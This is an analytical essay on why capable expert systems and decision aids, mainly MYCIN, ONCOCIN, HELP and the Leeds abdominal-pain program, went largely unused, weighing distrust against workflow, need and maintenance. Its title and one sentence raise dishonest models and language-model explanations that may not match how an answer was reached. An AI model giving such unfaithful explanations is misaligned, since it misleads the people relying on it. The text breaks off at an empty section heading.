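# Why capable AI tools went unused, and what this says about the cost of dishonest models

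## The claim and how a case can test it

Since the 1970s, researchers and companies have built computer programs that advise on work trained professionals normally do, such as diagnosing a disease or choosing a drug. Some of these programs did as well as the professionals in tests, or better, but few were used regularly, especially in medicine. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits, 1987), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reported that few programs, if any, had an active role as consultants to physicians. In the early 1990s, *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited* (Szolovits and Pauker) still described the use of such systems as "minuscule".

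A common explanation is that capable AI systems went unused because people had no good grounds for trusting them, either because nobody could verify how reliable the systems were or because the systems could not explain their answers. If that is right, the same seems to apply to present AI. Much of a model's capability would go unused if people could not trust it, including when it is not honest about what it knows.

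### Expert systems and decision aids

A decision aid is any tool that gives a person a prediction or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Examples include a printed card on which a nurse adds up points and a neural network that reads X-rays. An expert system is a decision aid too, a program that gives advice in a narrow field by applying rules or other knowledge taken from human specialists.

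Many expert systems hold their knowledge as if-then rules. In a program that advises on infections, one rule might run:

IF the patient has an organism that calls for treatment, THEN work out the best treatment.

The program cannot apply this rule until it knows whether the IF part holds. To find out, it looks for other rules that bear on the question, such as one that infers a likely organism from a laboratory result, and works backwards until it reaches facts the user can type in. It gives each conclusion a numerical score for how well the evidence supports it, and accepts the conclusion once the score passes a threshold. MYCIN, the Stanford program usually cited in arguments about unused AI, worked this way.

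Other medical programs compared a patient's findings with stored profiles of diseases instead of applying chains of rules. They ranked the diseases by a score that combined how often a finding occurs in the disease, how strongly it suggests the disease and how much it matters clinically. A rule-based program can list the rules it applied, but these matching programs, as Schwartz and colleagues pointed out, could not show a physician how they had reached a conclusion. A neural network gives its user even less to read, because its working consists of large arrays of numbers learned from data.

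### Who has argued it

The claim is nearly as old as the programs. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) reported that developers of expert systems increasingly saw explanation as important to getting their work accepted. Schwartz and colleagues argued that because physicians are professionally responsible for their patients, a program should give them its reasons, as a human consultant would, and that it was "obviously unreasonable" to rely on a program without explanations. Their article is awkward evidence for the claim, though, because most of it concerns programs that were not yet good enough.

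Later writers have applied the same reasoning to systems that learn from data. *An Early Stage Researcher's Primer on Systems Medicine Terminology* says that poor interpretability hinders the use of deep-learning tools in clinics, and that a general lack of engagement from clinicians may also hold back decision support. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made the broadest statement by a developer in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wrote that opaque models "are simply not used" in many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings, because nobody can fully set limits on their behavior and a few mistakes could do great harm. He gave no figures to support this, and he also hoped that interpretability research would give Anthropic a commercial advantage.

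The White House took a similar view three months later in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). It said the bottleneck was slow adoption rather than a shortage of models or tools. For healthcare and other critical sectors, it listed distrust or lack of understanding of the technology among the causes, along with complex regulation and missing standards. It also warned that unpredictable systems are hard to use where lives are at stake.

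In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew on their own list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. In most of these, institutions relied on simple, interpretable statistical models that were decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor gave safety as a major reason, since testers find it hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave in every condition of use. The list is the best general evidence for the claim, but it includes only tools that institutions adopted, not the complex models they turned down or their reasons. A simple regression also has other advantages, such as being cheap and needing little data.

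### Verifiable reliability and explanation

*The Trust Ceiling*, by the commentator williamtp, blames a combination of hallucination, inaccuracy, inconsistency and the inability to explain results for holding back trillions of dollars of value. That list combines two different complaints. The first concerns verifiable reliability, which is evidence, available to people other than the developer, of how often a system fails in the conditions where it will be used. The second concerns explanation, an account of why the system gave a particular answer, which may not match how it reached the answer. A hospital could count a program's errors over a thousand patients without learning why it made any of them, and a program could give a persuasive reason for every answer while being wrong a third of the time.

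Reliability is also distinct from capability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured it for AI agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions in software. They looked at whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it copes with small changes in its surroundings, whether its stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration), and how much harm its failures do. To measure consistency of outcomes, they ran each task several times and averaged (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the success rate on a task. An agent that always solves the same 80 tasks in a hundred and always fails the other 20 scores 1, while an agent with an 80% chance on every task scores 0.36, even though both succeed 80% of the time. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent but has to check everything the second one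 does. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

In practice, an explanation can help verify that a model is reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the health-records company Epic supplied to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, a common treatment for sepsis, so its predictions partly repeated diagnoses physicians had already made. Someone able to read the whole model might have noticed this immediately, but testing on past records did not reveal it.

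### Disuse, misuse and over-reliance

Not using a tool can be a mistake or good judgment. In research on automation in cockpits and factories, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished two errors. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and so failing to monitor it or letting it bias decisions. Here, disuse has a slightly stricter meaning: leaving an available tool unused, or ignoring its advice, when using it would have improved results.

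Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, give examples of both disuse and misuse. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See trace both errors to a mismatch between trust and what the automation can do, so more trust is not an improvement in itself. An explanation that made people accept every answer, right or wrong, would end disuse but lead to misuse.

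Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and even a sensitive detector can produce enough of them to lose its users. Suppose one patient in a thousand has a condition, and an alarm sounds for 99% of those patients and 2% of the rest. Among 100,000 patients, it will sound correctly 99 times and falsely 1,998 times, or about twenty false alarms for each true one. Nurses who stop answering the alarm distrust it because they have seen how it performs, not because it is opaque.

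### What a case has to show

A case supports the claim only if it meets three conditions, each harder to meet than it looks: the tool did well in a fair test, it then went unused, and distrust was the reason.

A fair test uses cases that the developers did not use to build the tool. The tool and the professionals get the same information, the judges don't know which answers came from the tool, and the conditions resemble ordinary work. These requirements matter because Epic's tool would have passed a less strict test.

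Tools can also go unused in several ways. A developer may withhold a tool, staff may ignore one they already have, or an organization may drop one after years of use. Strictly, "disuse" applies only to tools that people could have used, but cases where a developer withholds a tool for fear of what it might do bear on the claim just as directly.

Most cases become doubtful on the condition about cause. To meet it, a case must show that people would have used the tool if they could have verified or understood it, with the same accuracy and the same demands on their time. Non-use alone does not show this. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior, with other factors in between. An operator may trust a system and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources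 of misuse and disuse* (2002) also lists, among the causes of disuse, failing to notice that the automated option exists and misjudging how useful it would be.

### Rival reasons

The most common rival explanation is that using the tool takes too much time, typing and staff, and disrupts work too much. Szolovits and Pauker thought that perhaps the greatest limitation on medical decision support was the lack of patient data in a form that programs could read, together with the difficulty of fitting advice into a physician's day. Clinicians had to type in each patient's details by hand, often in a different format and vocabulary for each program. *Computer-Based Diagnostic Expert Systems in Rheumatology*, a 2014 review, reports that two groups of developers named data-entry time as the most limiting factor. Only one group reported that its diagnostic system was in clinical use, and that system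 was part of the clinic's own information system. A tool can also require changes across a whole organization. Narayanan and Kapoor cite factory electrification, which took decades to pay off because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it.

Fear of liability is only partly a rival explanation to distrust. A physician may fear a lawsuit over wrong advice, but if the fear exists because the physician could not check the advice, it is a form of distrust. The test is whether good evidence of accuracy would have removed the fear. The threat to professional standing is more clearly a separate explanation. William Schwartz, who later co-wrote the 1987 article, suggested in 1970 that physicians saw formal decision aids as a threat to their jobs and stature. Decades later, the informatics researcher Vimla Patel told Scientific American's *Reality Checkup* that "Doctors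 don't want to lose control". Proof of accuracy would not ease that worry and might make it worse.

A tool may also go unused because nobody felt a need for it. A hospital with many specialists may gain little from a program, even one that performs as well as a specialist. Much of the motive for the early medical programs was an expected shortage of physicians, but Szolovits and Pauker observed that by the 1990s people spoke of a glut.

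A tool can also fall out of use because nobody maintains it. Medical knowledge changes, so somebody has to keep revising the program, and Schwartz and colleagues noted that new rules often interfered with old ones in ways that were hard to foresee or repair. Users may have fully trusted a tool that fell out of use when its maintainers moved on.

The last rival explanation is that the tools performed poorly outside the laboratory. Schwartz and colleagues gave this as the main reason the programs of the 1970s and 1980s went unused. The disease-matching programs could hardly handle unusual forms of a disease, its development over time or the effects of earlier treatment. If that is why physicians ignored them, the physicians were right, and no capability was wasted.

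### Which evidence about reasons to believe

Developers' accounts are the most plentiful evidence and the weakest. Developers know their own program far better than the ward where it failed to catch on, and the same developer can give different explanations at different times. In 1987, the MIT computer scientist Peter Szolovits and his co-authors stressed that the programs were not reliable enough. A few years later, he and Stephen Pauker pointed to missing data and the physician's routine, and in Scientific American he talked about new technology slowing people down. These accounts are compatible, and each may have been right for its time, but anyone who quoted only one would make it seem that there was a single cause.

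What users say they want is somewhat better evidence, because it at least comes from users. The standard source, *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981), asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for a consultation program from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions came first, at 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. This doesn't prove that physicians cared more about explanation than accuracy, though writers often say it does. Physicians could care about errors without demanding perfection, and none of the 15 items asked for evidence of how often a program was right, so they could not rank verifiable reliability against explanation. The sample also leaned towards physicians curious about computing, since 85 of the 146 had signed up for a course on medical computing and only 41% of the comparison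 group replied.

The same survey shows that what users say they want may not predict what later keeps them from using a tool. The physicians gave a score of just 0.35 to the requirement that a program take little effort to learn or use. Of 17 possible effects of such programs, they thought a less efficient use of their time was the least likely. Yet developers later complained most about time and effort.

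What users do is stronger evidence than what they say, especially when the same people use the same tool with and without an explanation, or before and after seeing its error rate. If use rises when only that one thing changes, distrust was at least part of the cause of low use. Usage figures alone are much less informative because every other possible cause would also lead to low use.

A regulator's written requirement is the strongest evidence of a barrier because it applies to everyone, exists before any particular tool fails, and doesn't rely on people remembering why they rejected a tool. Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessments, where the law requires decisions to be explainable. Such a rule proves that lenders could not lawfully use an unexplainable tool for the job, but it doesn't prove that the tool was good or that lenders would otherwise have wanted it.

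All of this evidence comes from a selected sample. A program that beat the doctors and then went unused makes a good story, and university researchers who publish at length are the people most likely to record one. Schwartz and colleagues mention rule-based programs that were used in practice to interpret lung-function tests, diagnose faults on telephone lines and configure computers, but hardly anyone retells those successes. Weak tools that their owners quietly dropped leave even less of a record. The famous cases can therefore show that distrust sometimes kept a capable tool out of use, but not how often.

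## MYCIN, the infection adviser that could explain itself

MYCIN advised physicians on which antibiotics to give patients with severe infections. Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and colleagues built it at Stanford University in the 1970s, first for blood infections (bacteremia) and later also for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. In these illnesses a physician usually has to start treatment before the laboratory identifies the organism. The drugs must cover every likely cause, but each unnecessary drug adds side effects. The builders had found considerable evidence that physicians often chose antibiotics badly.

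### From rules to a prescription

MYCIN began with 200 rules and had almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, printed some of them in English. Slightly shortened, one runs:

IF nobody has identified the organism for certain, and it stains Gram-negative, and it is rod-shaped, and it grows in air, THEN there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.

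The Gram stain is a dye test that divides bacteria into two groups. The Enterobacteriaceae are a large family of bacteria, many of which live in the gut.

MYCIN worked backwards from the choice of drugs. To make that choice it needed the likely organisms, and to find those it needed the class of each organism in the patient's cultures, which led it to rules like this one. The builders chose this method largely because it let the program ask narrow questions with one- or two-word answers, so the program never had to understand free English. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter of their 1984 book on the project, they conceded that a physician who knew the crucial fact could not volunteer it and had to wait until MYCIN asked.

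Because the rules were separate, they could combine in ways nobody had spelled out. One rule recommends clindamycin or chloramphenicol (both with confidence 0.99) against the bacterium *Bacteroides*, and three other drugs with less confidence. Another excludes clindamycin and several other drugs if the patient has meningitis. For a patient with *Bacteroides* meningitis, chloramphenicol therefore ranks first, although neither rule covers that combination.

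The number attached to a conclusion is a certainty factor, which runs from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (Wyatt, 1999) explains that it measures how far the evidence raises an expert's belief in the conclusion, minus how far it raises the expert's disbelief. It is not a probability, so an expert who gives a conclusion 0.7 need not think it has a 0.3 chance of being wrong.

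Suppose the user is sure that an organism is Gram-negative and rod-shaped, but enters a certainty of only 0.5 that it grows in air. MYCIN multiplies the certainty of the weakest condition by the rule's own factor, so the rule supports Enterobacteriaceae with 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If a second rule supports the same conclusion with 0.5, MYCIN combines the two factors *x* and *y* as *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), which gives 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Each new supporting rule closes part of the remaining gap to 1, and the order of the rules does not affect the result. In the original scheme, MYCIN combined the evidence against a conclusion separately, then subtracted it, so a third rule with 0.2 against Enterobacteriaceae would lower the total to 0.5.

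According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the book, two members of the project varied the certainty factors over a wide range and MYCIN's decisions hardly changed. Most of the program's skill came from the content of its rules, which a physician could read.

### WHY and HOW

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts how Shortliffe added a RULE command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group then realized that an English translation would tell a physician why the program was asking a question. Randall Davis, who joined the project later, developed RULE into two commands, WHY and HOW.

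When MYCIN asked whether an organism grew in air, a user could type WHY to see the rule about Enterobacteriaceae that prompted the question. A second WHY showed the rule that used the organism's class, and further WHYs led up the chain of rules to the overall goal of choosing a treatment. Typing HOW showed the rules and facts behind a conclusion. After MYCIN gave its advice, the user could also type questions in English, though new users needed some time to learn which wordings worked.

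This kind of explanation is called a rule trace. It lists the rules the program applied, so a physician who disagreed with MYCIN could find the rule responsible. A language model's explanation, by contrast, may not match how the model reached its answer.

That rule was harder to judge, because MYCIN seldom stored the reason a rule was true. Definitions, causes and chance associations all took the same IF-THEN form. *Major Lessons from This Work* illustrates that the program could not tell the fact that all *E. coli* are Gram-negative rods from a chance finding that *E. coli* had infected proportionally more left-handed people at one hospital. The builders also found that the rules mixed medical facts with strategy, which made a single rule hard to understand on its own. Wyatt later judged MYCIN's rule traces inadequate for most purposes other than debugging.

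### The meningitis evaluation

In each of the first two evaluations, infectious-disease specialists reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with bacteremia, and approval was about 75%. The builders had wanted 90% before offering the program for clinical use, but they didn't know what a human specialist would score. The reviewers also knew they were judging a computer, which may have made them stricter. One objected that MYCIN lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

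*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) dealt with both problems. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules picked ten difficult past cases from a county hospital, including viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous disease. The researchers summarized each patient's pre-treatment findings. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student all recommended treatment from the same summaries, and the humans could consult textbooks and take as long as they liked. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received to these recommendations.

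Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on meningitis, then judged the ten prescriptions for each patient. The prescriptions came in random order and a standard format, and the judges did not know that one prescriber was a computer. They marked each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The first two marks counted as acceptable, and every prescriber received 80 ratings.

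| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases that missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
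| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN also recommended drugs sparingly. The county hospital's physicians never missed a treatable organism either, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and one drug or none would have been enough in six of them. In the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had recommended penicillin alone, and many judges preferred two drugs.

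The result is better evidence that MYCIN equaled the Stanford specialists than that it surpassed them. It beat the best faculty member by two ratings out of 80, on only ten patients. A reanalysis in *The Problem of Evaluation* estimated that two of these specialists would disagree four times in ten over whether a prescription was acceptable. It also scored the judges' own recommendations by the other judges' verdicts, and half of the judges did better than MYCIN. The original study used tidy written summaries instead of patients on a ward, and it did not measure whether physicians would consult the program, follow its advice or cure more people with it.

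Still, few expert systems of the time had been formally evaluated, and MYCIN's evaluation appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, where any physician could read it. By 1979 MYCIN had public evidence of how well it performed and a way of explaining its answers, the two things whose absence is supposed to keep capable tools out of use.

### Why nobody used it

MYCIN never entered routine care. Its builders never put it on a ward, so physicians did not turn it down, although a common story blames liability and distrust. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains that the program worked and that the builders could have tried it in a clinic with little extra effort. They held back because they expected physicians to reject it for "mundane reasons" unrelated to the quality of its decisions.

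Most of these reasons concern workflow, meaning the time, typing, staff and disruption that using a tool demands. A physician considering an antibiotic would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of questions, often by copying out laboratory results already on other Stanford computers. MYCIN ran on a shared research machine, and when that was busy, pauses between questions could stretch a consultation to 30 minutes or an hour. The builders considered linking it to the laboratory computers but lacked the resources, and the research machine would have been too unreliable for clinical service anyway. Giving MYCIN its own computer was unrealistic for a program of that size, and the builders did not want to rewrite it in another programming language.

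Physicians did not feel a need for MYCIN either. Most seemed quite satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. In *Anticipating the Second Decade*, Shortliffe and Clancey distinguished a demonstrated need, such as data showing that physicians as a group prescribe badly, from a recognized need, which the individual physician has to feel. The builders had data showing a demonstrated need, but such data do not convince any particular physician that he or she is among those who prescribe badly.

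The other reasons came from within the project. Two of its medical experts were leaving Stanford just when the program needed knowledge about more kinds of infection. Agencies that paid for clinical tools wanted a finished product, and after the first three years the project could get funding only for its computer-science work. The builders had also become more interested in MYCIN's technical shortcomings than in clinical trials, and they stopped active work on it in late 1978. Over the next five years, new antibiotics called third-generation cephalosporins changed the treatment of many common infections, and MYCIN's knowledge went badly out of date.

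Liability plays almost no part in this account. Yu and colleagues listed legal implications among the questions still open, along with cost and acceptability, and Shortliffe and Clancey named liability as one of several practical barriers facing medical expert systems in general. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, MYCIN's builders wrote that a program had to show physicians its reasoning, because physicians who did not understand the alternatives to a treatment might be legally negligent. They did not give liability as a reason for shelving MYCIN. They said nobody used it routinely because the computers it needed were too expensive, its interface was deficient and its medical scope was too narrow to justify the cost.

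This account comes from MYCIN's developers and records how they expected physicians to behave, not how any physician did. It is more believable than most such accounts because the developers blame the program's inconvenience and their own loss of interest instead of the users. But it leaves open whether physicians would have trusted a faster MYCIN. The case neither supports nor refutes the claim that distrust keeps capable tools out of use, because the project ended before trust could affect whether physicians used the program.

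### What physicians said they wanted

The builders had long been convinced that physicians would not accept a program that couldn't explain its advice, and they thought this was largely why earlier statistical programs had failed. They admitted this was intuition and that only a controlled study in a clinic could show whether explanations made a difference. In 1980 they sent out a questionnaire instead of running such a study.

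The physicians in Teach and Shortliffe's survey ranked the ability to explain first among the requirements for a program. They ranked being able to use the program at any time and place second, at 1.14 on a scale from −2 to +2, and MYCIN did not offer this. They were most opposed to a program becoming the standard for acceptable medical practice (−0.80). On average they thought it slightly unlikely that such programs would cause serious legal and ethical problems such as malpractice, and they were more inclined to expect government control, higher costs and patients blaming the computer for mistakes.

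The physicians rated programs in general, and 46% of them had no experience with computers. Physicians in private practice, for whom researchers designed many of the programs, had lower expectations than academic physicians. Some physicians answered the questionnaire again after the computing course, which was taught by people who built such programs. They demanded more of the programs than before, but did not approve of significantly more uses for computers.

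Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject even an accurate program if it gave its advice dogmatically. Their survey can't establish that, because it didn't give respondents a program to try. It also can't explain what happened to MYCIN, because the builders had stopped working on MYCIN almost two years earlier.

### ONCOCIN and HELP

The builders applied what they had learned from MYCIN to ONCOCIN, a program that advised on chemotherapy for patients in experimental treatment plans at Stanford. They began in 1979 by studying how information moved through the clinic. Physicians already filled in a paper flow sheet at each visit, so ONCOCIN showed the same sheet on a screen, and physicians filled it in with a special 21-key pad. Meanwhile, a separate part of the program worked out the treatment, and its recommendation was generally ready by the time they finished. Physicians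 needed half an hour of training, and each session took 5 to 7 minutes and replaced the paper form.

Physicians began using ONCOCIN in May 1981. They complained about being interrupted with extra questions and having to justify even tiny dose changes, and the team changed the program to address both complaints. ONCOCIN immediately became more attractive when it also started printing the progress notes that physicians would otherwise have had to dictate, although its medical advice had not improved.

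Both programs could explain themselves, ONCOCIN by showing a brief justification for each dose on the screen. The most obvious difference between them was how much they disrupted their users' work, so the comparison is suggestive, but it is far from a controlled experiment. Oncologists helped design ONCOCIN, and most of its knowledge came from written treatment plans that its users were supposed to follow anyway. Users could check its advice against a document they already accepted, so it needed less trust than MYCIN would have. ONCOCIN's use was also still limited at the time of the 1984 book. It covered only some patients and some types of cancer, and its builders called it an exception to the clinic's daily routine.

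HELP became part of the routine throughout the 520-bed LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City, where it had been running since 1967 (Gardner, Pryor and Warner, 1999, *The HELP Hospital Information System*). It held laboratory results, prescriptions, nurses' notes and much else, and its medical rules ran automatically whenever new data arrived. If the laboratory reported a high potassium level, for example, HELP paged the patient's nurse without anyone having to start a consultation or type in the result. In the late 1990s staff logged on more than 12,000 times in a typical day, mostly for three minutes or less. But that figure covers all uses of the system, so it is weak evidence of how much anyone relied on its advice. Physicians accounted for only 11.1% of the logons and mainly looked up data.

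The closest comparison with MYCIN is HELP's advice on antibiotics. In a 1989 study, reminders to physicians raised compliance with the rules for preventive antibiotics in surgical patients from 40% to 58%, while wound infections fell from 1.8% to 0.9%. The hospital later put the reminders on the surgical schedule, and by 1994 compliance had reached 99.1%. Gardner and colleagues attribute the later increase to this change, which suggests that staff had overlooked the advice more than they had distrusted it. A newer program, the "antibiotic assistant", did much of what MYCIN had been meant to do. It reduced costs, excessive doses, and the use of drugs to which patients had reported allergies.

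These are mostly before-and-after figures from the hospital that developed HELP, so other changes may have contributed. But randomized trials elsewhere found that computer advice could change what physicians did. Wyatt cites a 1998 review in which 33 of 45 trials of systems advising on treatment or prevention showed clear improvements in clinical practice, compared with one of five trials of diagnostic systems. None of these results show that explanations were unnecessary, and HELP's designers had also required it to explain any decision it suggested.

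*Evaluation of User Acceptance of a Clinical Expert System* (Gardner and Lundsgaarde, 1994) reports a survey of HELP's users in 1989 and 1990, to which 246 of 360 physicians and 374 of 960 nurses replied. Contrary to the common story about physicians' fears, the physicians did not think that relying on the computer increased their liability or reduced their power to decide. Both groups found computerized decision support useful, but they most valued quick access to laboratory results. Among the system's features, 132 physicians ranked this access first, while only 20 ranked pharmacy alerts first. The nurses' complaints included slow responses, downtime, too few terminals and having to record the same thing twice.

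The survey may make HELP look better than it was, because Gardner had helped build the system and the physicians' forms had their names on them. It is still better evidence than Teach and Shortliffe's about what happens when clinicians have a decision aid, because most respondents had one at work. Staff who used HELP routinely were more satisfied with it than occasional users, while age, specialty and general experience with computers made no difference. Gardner and Lundsgaarde inferred that the best way to overcome a negative attitude to a system is to use it, but people may also use a system more because they like it.

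Even so, HELP spread slowly. By 1998 it was running in nine hospitals of the group that owned LDS Hospital and in five others. Gardner and colleagues blamed staff who were not ready to change how they worked, too few people with a clear idea of what a clinical system was for, high initial costs, slow returns and a design that covered only inpatients. They did not mention distrust of the system's advice. At the first of the group's other hospitals to install HELP, a manager with an accounting background was given the job, and within a year the system had begun to look like a billing program.

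## The Leeds program for abdominal pain

Doctors never used MYCIN on a ward, but several hospitals routinely used a British program from the same decade. The surgeon Tim de Dombal and his team at the University of Leeds built it to help doctors diagnose acute abdominal pain, new pain that has lasted no more than a week. The doctor has to decide quickly whether the patient needs an operation, because an inflamed appendix can burst (perforate) if surgeons wait. But about half of the patients who reach hospital have "non-specific" pain, which usually goes away without anyone finding a cause, and surgery doesn't help them.

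### How the program worked

The doctor examined the patient and filled in a form with about 36 items, such as where the pain began, how bad it was and whether the abdomen was rigid. From these the program calculated the probability of each of seven conditions, one of which was non-specific pain. It used Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For a disease *D* and findings *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it worked out

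P(*D*) × P(*s*₁ | *D*) × P(*s*₂ | *D*) × … × P(*s*ₙ | *D*).

P(*D*) is the share of earlier patients who had the disease, and P(*s*₁ | *D*) is the share of patients with that disease who had the first finding. The program did this calculation for every disease and then scaled the results so that they added up to 1.

Suppose only appendicitis and non-specific pain are possible, and that 35 of 100 earlier patients had appendicitis. The new patient's pain has moved to the lower right, as it does in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 15% of the others. The patient also has rebound tenderness (it hurts when the doctor stops pressing), which occurs in 70% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of the others. Appendicitis scores 35 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 14.7 and non-specific pain scores 65 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 1.95. The probability of appendicitis is therefore 14.7 / 16.65, or 88%.

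Multiplying in this way assumes that the findings are independent among patients with the same disease, which is often false. Say the doctor also records tense abdominal muscles, and that this sign always accompanies rebound tenderness. The second sign adds no information, but the program would multiply by 0.7 and 0.2 again and raise the probability to 96%.

The team took more care over the data than over the formula. Hasman recounts in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that they checked whether different doctors recorded each item in the same way, dropped the items that doctors interpreted too differently, and defined the rest precisely. They took the frequencies from real patients because the program did markedly worse with clinicians' own estimates. The resulting model was intelligible, meaning that a person could read, check and correct all of its workings. A doctor with the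 table of frequencies and enough time could have reproduced any of its answers by hand.

### The trials in Leeds

During 1971 the team tested the program on 304 patients in a surgical unit at Leeds General Infirmary. They entered what the registrar, a doctor in specialist training, had found on first seeing each patient, and did not show the program's answers to the doctors treating them. The final diagnosis usually came from an operation. The program's most probable diagnosis was right in 279 cases (91.8%), while the most senior doctor who saw each patient was right in 242 (79.6%). The program identified 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis and misdiagnosed non-specific pain as appendicitis six times, while the senior doctors made that mistake 27 times.

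The test was fair in most respects. The patients were new to the program, and the senior doctors even had an advantage, because they often arrived hours later, when the signs were clearer. But the developers ran the trial in their own hospital, and a research assistant typed in the data.

The trial continued until August 1972. In their 1974 follow-up, de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported on 552 patients. The program was right in 91.5% of cases and the senior doctors in 81.2%. They also found that the doctors became much better at diagnosis during the trial. The share of inflamed appendices that perforated before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, and surgeons performed far fewer unnecessary operations. After the trial closed, both rates moved back towards their old levels. De Dombal and colleagues suggested that doctors had benefited from constant feedback and from the discipline of preparing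 data for a computer. Doctors could get both without taking the program's advice, or even without a program.

### Eight hospitals

The largest study, *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986), covered 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors in eight English centres. It compared a baseline period with a later test period in which hospitals had the forms and a desktop computer. The first doctor to see the patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases at baseline and 65.3% in the test period. Perforated appendices fell from 23.7% to 11.5% of appendicitis cases, and the rate of operations that found nothing needing surgery fell by almost half. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

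A before-and-after comparison like this can't separate the program's effect from that of everything else that changed when it arrived. The doctors now had a form that prompted them to ask every question and commit to a diagnosis. Some received regular feedback on their results, and all knew that researchers were watching, which can improve people's work (the Hawthorne effect). Part of the gain came from doctors recording a diagnosis more often, because Adams and colleagues counted a missing diagnosis as an error. The share of patients without one fell from 14% to 2%.

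To separate these effects, four of the hospitals gave different groups of doctors different parts of the package. Forms alone raised initial accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7%, and forms with the computer raised it to 64.8%, so on these figures the computer added about eight percentage points. Adams and colleagues also introduced the parts at different times in these hospitals, to allow for the Hawthorne effect.

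Later estimates were lower. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) objected that the eight centres had followed different protocols and were in effect eight separate studies. It cites a reanalysis by Friedman and Wyatt of a 27-point gain in accuracy six months after the system arrived. Friedman and Wyatt attributed about 14 points to the forms, 13 to monthly feedback and only one to the computer's advice.

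Liu and colleagues found just one randomized trial that measured what the program did for patients. Wellwood and colleagues had divided 40 doctors into four groups, with these results:

| Doctors' group | Patients | Appendicitis cases the doctor recognized | Patients admitted to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 1,610 | 28.4% | 42.8% |
| Forms | 1,598 | 42.4% | 38.2% |
| Forms and computer | 986 | 47.9% | 38.5% |
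| Forms, computer and monthly feedback | 999 | 45.6% | 34.2% |

Adding the computer to the forms made no difference to admissions, and its apparent effect on recognizing appendicitis is based on fewer than 100 cases in each group. The trial may also share patients with the 1986 study. The group without a tool had 689 admissions, the same number that Adams and colleagues gave for Whipps Cross Hospital in London during its baseline period. Admissions in the other three groups add up to 1,332, the hospital's figure for the test period. The "no tool" patients were therefore probably admitted before the hospital introduced the system. If so, only the comparisons among the three groups with forms have the benefit of randomization.

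Even those comparisons measure the effect of offering doctors the computer rather than of using it. Doctors in the computer groups used it in half of eligible cases, and had its output before making their diagnosis in only 39%.

De Dombal reached a similar conclusion about the source of the benefit, although as the program's inventor he had every reason to give its advice more of the credit. *Computer-aided decision support in acute abdominal pain* (De Dombal, 1990) drew on studies of nearly 100,000 patients and argued that the gains were substantial but came mostly from the constant stimulus the system gave doctors.

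### Accuracy away from Leeds

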